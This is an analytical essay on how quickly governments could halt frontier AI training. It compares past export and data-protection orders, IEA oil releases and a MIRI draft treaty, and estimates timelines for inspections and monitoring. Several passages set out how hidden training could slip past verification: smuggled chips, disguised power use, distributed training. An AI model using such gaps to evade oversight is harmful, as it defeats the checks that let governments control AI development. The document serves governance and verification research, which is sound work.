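On 17 October 2023 the US Commerce Department announced wider chip controls that were to take effect after 30 days. On 23 October it notified Nvidia that the controls on its most powerful data-centre chips applied at once. The notice brought the stop forward by more than three weeks, which gives a rough measure of the time saved by using a notice instead of an ordinary rule.

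The government stopped sales of another Nvidia chip, the H20, on 9 April 2025. Nvidia had designed the chip for China to comply with the earlier controls. The company reported no H20 sales to customers in China in its next full quarter, from late April to late July, which is good evidence that the order worked. The government began granting licences that summer.

After a ban on sales, buyers can still train AI models on the chips they already have. In October 2023, an order immediately stopped Nvidia from selling H800 chips to China without a licence. More than a year later, in December 2024, DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 of them.

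### Comparing the orders

Days in the table run from the legal act.

| Order | What it restricted | Legal act | When the company stopped | End of the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 and H100, United States | Sales to China and Russia | 26 August 2022 | Bound at once, no date for the last shipment | General rule announced on day 42 |
| ChatGPT, Italy | Use of Italians' data, and so public access | 30 March 2023 | Day 1 | Day 29 |
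| DeepSeek, Italy | Use of Italians' data | 30 January 2025 | No clear date | None known |
| Nvidia H20, United States | Sales to China | 9 April 2025 | Bound at once, no date for the last shipment | Licences from summer 2025 |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, United States | Foreign access, and so all public access | 12 June 2026 | Day 0, in under five hours | Day 18 |

Only two of the five orders have a firm compliance date. In both, a single company ran the service from computers it controlled or rented, so it could cut off access without recalling anything from its customers. The number of users seems to have made no difference, since Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people and still withdrew it the same evening. Nobody could withdraw a model this way once people had downloaded its weights.

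The companies that complied also had strong reasons to. According to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public, and a recent funding round had valued it at $965 billion. It was already fighting the Pentagon in court over another matter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued days earlier that the government should be able to block dangerous models, so open defiance would have looked odd. Nvidia needed the government's permission for future exports.

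The sample probably also favours quick compliance because is-informed letters are confidential, and the public learned of these because the companies disclosed them. If a company resisted a letter or negotiated for weeks before obeying, outsiders might never find out. Just Security describes the letters as fairly regular in the chip trade, so the published cases are only some of them.

### Training runs and joint orders

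No government is publicly known to have ordered a company to stop a training run. The closest cases concern training data. On 2 July 2024 Brazil's data protection authority ordered Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to stop using Brazilians' personal data to train AI or face a daily fine. Meta could still train on other data. The authority lifted the ban on 30 August, after Meta agreed to tell users more clearly how they could object.

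An order to stop training would also be harder to check from outside. Journalists and customers could see within minutes that Fable 5 had gone offline, but a training run has no public users to notice that it has stopped. The speed of the June order is therefore good evidence of how fast a company can withdraw a service, but much weaker evidence of how fast a government could confirm that training had ended.

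None of the five orders was a joint action by several states. The US order to Anthropic cut off US allies, and there is no sign that the US government consulted them first. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, complained that a country dependent on others for technology could be "unplugged overnight". Al Carns, a former British armed forces minister, said that British researchers, companies and hospitals had lost access to a model they were studying or testing.

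European data protection authorities responded to Italy's ChatGPT order by setting up a task force on 13 April 2023 to share information, but no other European authority took the service offline. After the DeepSeek order, South Korea's regulator acted separately. On its recommendation, DeepSeek suspended new downloads there on 15 February 2025, but people who already had the app could keep using it.

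The closest example of a coordinated stop is the export controls on machines that make advanced chips. The United States restricted exports of these machines to China in October 2022, and Japan and the Netherlands reportedly agreed to follow in late January 2023. Japan's controls took effect on 23 July and the Dutch controls on 1 September, about six and seven months after the agreement. Both governments used ordinary national regulations and gave companies time to prepare, so they could presumably have moved faster in an emergency. But the three allied governments broadly agreed on the aim and still took almost 11 months to put their controls in place, whereas one government decided on and enforced the Anthropic order in a single day.

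## Which oil-release delays would recur in an AI halt

An argument from oil releases to an AI halt rests on three premises:

- Governments with standing legal powers can act within days.
- A joint decision still leaves each country to take its own legal steps.
- After those steps, physical work sets the remaining time.

The oil releases support the premises about legal powers and national steps. They contradict the premise about physical work, because finding buyers and waiting for them to collect the oil usually took much longer than pumping it. In an AI halt, governments would have nothing to sell, but they would need time to check that other countries' companies had stopped.

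### Testing the premises

A standing legal power lets a government act quickly. The US government has authorised each release since 2005 within about a day of the IEA's announcement, and Spain and Japan took five or six days in March 2026. But Spain took 46 days for the second release of 2022 under the same legal power it used in 2026, so having the power doesn't guarantee a quick decision.

Few governments seem to have an equivalent power over AI training. The US order to Anthropic took about a day, but it relied on export law and did not restrict training. *The Law of Stop* (2026) lists the provisions for halting AI in forty laws and other instruments. Utah's AI law and twelve states' chatbot laws have none. California gives a company 96 hours to revoke a customer's licence after learning that the customer has disabled the labelling of AI-made content. China requires companies to stop generating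 illegal content. Both rules cover the output of finished systems, so they wouldn't stop a training run.

After a joint decision to halt AI, each country would still have plenty to do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty for a halt. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to prevent superintelligence, AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task, until developers can build it safely. Under the draft, each government would ban large training runs on its own territory, assign an agency to enforce the treaty's limits on research, and pass any laws needed to punish violations.

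In an AI halt, governments would also have a reason to wait for one another. A country that stops its AI companies first may lose its lead, so it will want evidence that its rivals have stopped too. The time needed to get that evidence, or verification delay, has no equivalent in oil releases. Spain lost nothing in 2022 by releasing oil before or after Japan. The IEA asks members what they have released, but no member has to inspect another's storage tanks before releasing its own oil.

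The oil releases would have been very fast without commercial delays. The first loaned barrel moved three days after the authorisation in 2005, and Japan's national crude moved ten days after the decision in 2026. An AI halt needs no buyers, so the long time the oil releases took to finish is a poor guide to how long a halt would take.

### Permission, enforcement and partial compliance

Lowering a stockholding obligation only permits companies to draw down their stocks, whereas an AI halt would forbid developers from doing profitable work. The nearest equivalent in oil is Poland's power to order companies to draw down stocks. Even then, a refiner short of crude may be glad to comply, while an AI developer would have to give up the work its investors funded.

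Enforcement between countries is harder still. The MIRI draft starts with diplomacy and sanctions, and allows sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes as a last resort. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes much weaker enforcement, in which no country can switch off another's chips and countries comply mainly because cheating would damage their reputation. The IEA works in roughly this way, as Spain's apparently unpunished delay in 2022 suggests.

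The IEA can tolerate delays because each member's oil adds to the total supply. By mid-November 2026, members had released 87 per cent of the oil they had promised from stocks, so the market had received most of the benefit. But if companies with 87 per cent of the world's AI chips stopped training, the other companies could continue and eventually overtake them.

How soon developers outside a pause would catch up depends on how far behind they start. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer might take a couple of years to catch up.

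*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) gives a longer time for the first case. In its model, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has halted, because much of the follower's progress comes from copying the leader. A follower with as much computing power as the leader needs only 4.4 months. The time also shrinks during a pause, from 12 months at the start to 5.74 months after two years. These are rough figures from a worked example, but they suggest that a few days' difference between countries' orders would do little harm, while a six-month difference could defeat the purpose of the halt.

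Critics of the MIRI proposal object that countries outside the agreement would carry on, and that fear of being overtaken would stop others from joining. MIRI replies that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and access to cloud computing could succeed without every country. The reply is reasonable for countries that must import or rent chips. It is weaker for a country that already has a large stock, because cutting off supplies doesn't stop it from using the chips it has. China's participation therefore matters much more to a halt than any single IEA member's does to an oil release.

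### Institutions and other models

Before each release, the IEA already had a treaty, a procedure and officials who knew the procedure. The MIRI draft would create two similar bodies. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would make the main decisions. A technical body would keep the registers and coordinate inspections, and could order a pause in any training run it was monitoring. In an emergency, its director could also immediately tighten the limits on training for 30 days.

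Under the 1974 treaty, the IEA's emergency measures go ahead unless a large majority stops them. The MIRI draft instead requires both council members to agree to any new step, including surprise inspections, so either country could apparently veto an inspection of its own data centres. This requirement was probably hard to avoid, since neither government would join a body that could outvote it. But it would also let either one delay the council's decisions for as long as it liked.

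Chatham House, a London research institute, finds that the response to the 2008 financial crisis succeeded partly because regulators and laws already existed. It also credits the International Atomic Energy Agency with giving governments a place to negotiate about nuclear safety after the Chernobyl accident. For AI, it recommends that states agree on procedures before a crisis so that they are ready to use. The oil releases of 1991 and 2005 fit this advice well.

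Most proposals for a halt are modelled on arms control rather than oil stock releases. The MIRI draft borrows from treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons and from the 1922 naval treaty. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes a "pause button" for large training runs, also draws on financial regulation and emergency mobilisation. *International AI Institutions*, the Institute for Law & AI's review of proposals for new organisations, lists seven types, of which "stabilization and emergency response" is the closest to the IEA.

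Arms control is the better model for verification, because weapons treaties are made between rivals who expect each other to cheat, whereas IEA members are mostly allies who want the same thing. The IEA is more useful for timing, because it has put a prepared emergency plan into effect six times and many of the national steps are dated.

There is also a case against any halt, however quickly governments could carry it out. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan would mean giving up useful AI, ending the American lead, imposing costs on industry and risking leaks of secrets to inspectors. They also accept that a government could misuse the tracking of chips and researchers against its own people, but they think a small number of people controlling superintelligence would be a worse threat to freedom. Someone who doubts that superintelligence is close, or so dangerous, has much less reason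 to accept these drawbacks. An oil release requires a much smaller sacrifice, since a government can usually refill its reserve later.

### Stopping a training run

Developers regularly save a copy of a model during training so that a breakdown doesn't destroy weeks of work. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports on a run that used 504 chips. Each save took 18 to 32 seconds, and the developers saved every 2.2 hours at first and every 81.5 minutes later. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) gives an interval of 48 minutes for Ling-1T, a much larger model.

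A company could therefore save its work and stop within minutes. If it cut the power without saving, it would lose the work done since the last save. In 23 abrupt stops of the smaller run, that loss averaged about an hour. The largest training runs use far more than 504 chips and may take longer to save, but even an hour-long save would hardly affect a timeline measured in days.

The saved copy also makes a halt easy to reverse. A company can resume a saved run as soon as it has the chips and nobody is monitoring it, whereas a government can't take back oil that has reached a refinery. Destroying the copy wouldn't solve this, because a company can't easily prove that it kept no others. Barnett notes that the weights of the largest openly available models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

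Stopping training also leaves open what else the chips may do. The MIRI draft lets companies keep running existing models, partly because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to speed up AI research much. That reason now looks out of date, given estimates that Mythos sped up Anthropic's research. A halt that covered only training would let this research continue.

Stopping the use of such a model is much harder than stopping its training. According to Barnett, a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may need only a few to run. To stop its use, inspectors would have to watch small groups of chips as well as the biggest data centres.

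Governments could instead switch off all the chips at known sites. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes this as fairly simple if the AI is confined to data centres. It would also be the easiest kind of halt to check, because inspectors would only have to see that the machines have no power. But customers would lose every AI service that relied on those sites, which is why Barnett treats it as a last resort. A government in a hurry might switch everything off for a few days and restore permitted services as inspectors arrived.

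This assumes that training needs large sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) warns that a network of many small, separately owned machines might one day train or run a model, leaving no obvious place to stop it.

### Finding the sites and checking them

The MIRI draft bans training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. It measures the size of a cluster (a group of connected chips) by the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same computing power. The table compares how long a cluster of each size would take to reach the limit with the date by which governments should be monitoring clusters of that size.

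| Cluster size (H100 equivalents) | Time to reach the limit | Proposed start of monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

Monitoring would begin just before a cluster could finish a banned run started on day 0, except at the largest clusters, which could finish one in an afternoon. But a run 100 times bigger would take a cluster of 100,000 chips about 12 days, so inspectors who arrived on day 1 could still interrupt the most ambitious projects.

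The first day's target looks achievable only with preparation. The draft assumes that governments already track every cluster above 1,000 chips, have trained staff, and have found places to put confiscated or relocated hardware. The biggest sites are easy to find, because they use as much electricity as a small city and their power lines are visible from space. Below about 1,000 chips, officials would depend more on sales records, interviews and informers.

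Smuggled chips are the most obvious gap, because they may be missing from ordinary sales records. Scher and colleagues think smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China by 2025. Even 100,000 chips would be enough for one of the largest clusters in the table, though putting them all in one place would make them much easier to detect.

Once inspectors know where a site is, they can count its chips and put up cameras straight away. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, conclude that inspections could begin immediately, while most of the other methods they examine need years of research. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) agrees that inspections are ready to use, but notes that they need many staff and can't watch a site continuously. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying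 International Agreements on AI*, add that whistleblower programmes and interviews with employees also need little preparation.

If companies may keep running existing models, inspectors must distinguish that work from training, which they can't do by counting chips. One method is to limit how much data can pass between groups of chips, because training usually moves much more data between them than answering users does. Scher and Thiergart think this would take only small changes to existing equipment, though inspectors would need physical access to install and check the limits.

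Power meters might also reveal hidden training, because training makes a data centre's electricity use rise and fall about once a second. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested a method that looks for this pattern. It caught at least 87 per cent of hidden runs within a day, even when the operator used the best disguise they found. But the tests used simulated data, so the method might do worse in a real data centre, and other work with a similar rhythm can cause false alarms.

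Monitoring built into the chips would be more convenient, but the MIRI draft cites an estimate that a version secure enough to use against capable governments would take two to five years to develop. Until then, a quick halt would depend mostly on in-person inspections.

Governments would eventually have to limit research as well, because better methods let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations. By one estimate that Scher and colleagues use, the number needed each year is about a third of the previous year's. Barnett expects that any restraint lasting more than a few months would need some limits on research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check such limits, from search warrants to reviews of training code, though some are not ready for use. These checks would make little difference to the first weeks of a halt.

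### Deadlines compared with the IEA's 15 days

The IEA's response plan gives members 15 days to begin a release but no deadline for finishing it. The deadlines in the MIRI draft vary much more.

| Duty in the MIRI draft | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Stop training above the limit | No grace period |
| Admit inspectors to a suspected site | 24 hours |
| Explain a suspected violation | 5 days |
| Declare all clusters above 16 chips and move them to monitored sites | 120 days |
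| Give notice before leaving the agreement | 12 months |

The 120-day deadline is eight times as long as the IEA's limit, but it is a deadline for finishing. The 2011 oil release took 84 days from the announcement to its official end, and the 2026 release was still running in November, far past 120 days. A 120-day deadline is ambitious for finding and moving thousands of groups of chips.

The draft also contradicts itself on this point. Its main text requires governments to locate and consolidate every cluster above 16 chips within 120 days, but the schedule in its appendix allows two years for the smallest of them. A government could keep to the schedule and still break the agreement. Another passage suggests a slower start, with ten days for clusters above 100,000 chips and 30 more for those above 10,000. The draft describes its numbers as guesses, so these differences matter less than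 they would in a final treaty.

The 120 days begin when the agreement enters into force. The other periods begin later, with a call for an inspection, a complaint from another member or a notice of withdrawal. None of these periods includes the time to negotiate and ratify the agreement. The IEA's 15 days run under a treaty that members accepted decades ago. A fair comparison has to assume either that an AI treaty already exists or that governments still have to create one.

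Finke recommends four months' notice for leaving an agreement, compared with twelve in the MIRI draft. Finke bases this on the fastest construction of a leading data centre so far, which took about four months. The notice period would give members time to respond if a country outside the agreement suddenly began building one. The longer period in the MIRI draft lets inspectors remove or disable a departing country's chips before it leaves.

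### A hypothetical timeline

Suppose the United States, China and several other governments jointly announce a halt to training above an agreed level, while existing models keep running. Day 0 is the day of the announcement. Governments in the "laws in place" column already have the power to stop training, a list of large sites and trained inspectors. Governments in the other column use whatever powers they have and write new rules where they have none.

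"Recorded" means a government has taken a comparable step in that time, though applying the figure to a halt is a judgement. All other figures are assumed, including those from the MIRI draft.

| Step | Laws in place | No laws in place |
|---|---|---|
| First national order | Day 0 (recorded: US oil releases of 2005 and 2026) | Day 1 (recorded: US order to Anthropic) |
| First company stops training | Day 0 (assumed) | Day 1 (assumed) |
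| Last national order | Day 6 (recorded: Spain's oil release, March 2026) | About day 210 (recorded: Dutch controls on chip-making machines, 2023) |
| Last company stops training | Day 6 (assumed) | About day 210 (assumed) |
| Inspectors are monitoring all sites above 10,000 chips | Day 7 (assumed) | About day 250 (assumed) |
| Inspectors are monitoring all sites above 100 chips | Day 106 (assumed) | About day 330 (assumed) |

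The assumption that companies stop on the day of the order is based on Anthropic, which withdrew its models in under five hours. With laws in place, monitoring follows the schedule in the MIRI appendix, counted from the last national order. Without those laws, it follows the slower 40-day start for large sites and the 120-day limit for the rest. Once monitoring began, confirming that a site had stopped training would take at least a day, if power meters work as well in practice as in the simulations.

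For the largest sites, the two columns differ by about 243 days. The wait for national rules accounts for 204 of them, and the slower start to inspections for the other 39. The wait for rules may be shorter in a halt than it was for the Dutch controls, because the Dutch government gave companies time to prepare and was not responding to an emergency. But the Netherlands used ordinary regulations, and a country that needed a new law could take longer.

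The early American order in the "no laws" column is also doubtful. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months. If American companies stopped on day 1 and Chinese companies kept going until day 210, most of that lead could disappear. The US government would have a strong reason to delay its order until China was ready, so the first company might not stop until months after the announcement.

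With laws in place, a gap of six days between the first and last orders would matter little. The more serious risk is that a government with the power to act hesitates to use it. If one country with a large developer took 46 days, as Spain did in 2022, inspectors would not be monitoring all of its largest sites until day 47. The other governments would have to decide whether to keep their own companies from training until then.
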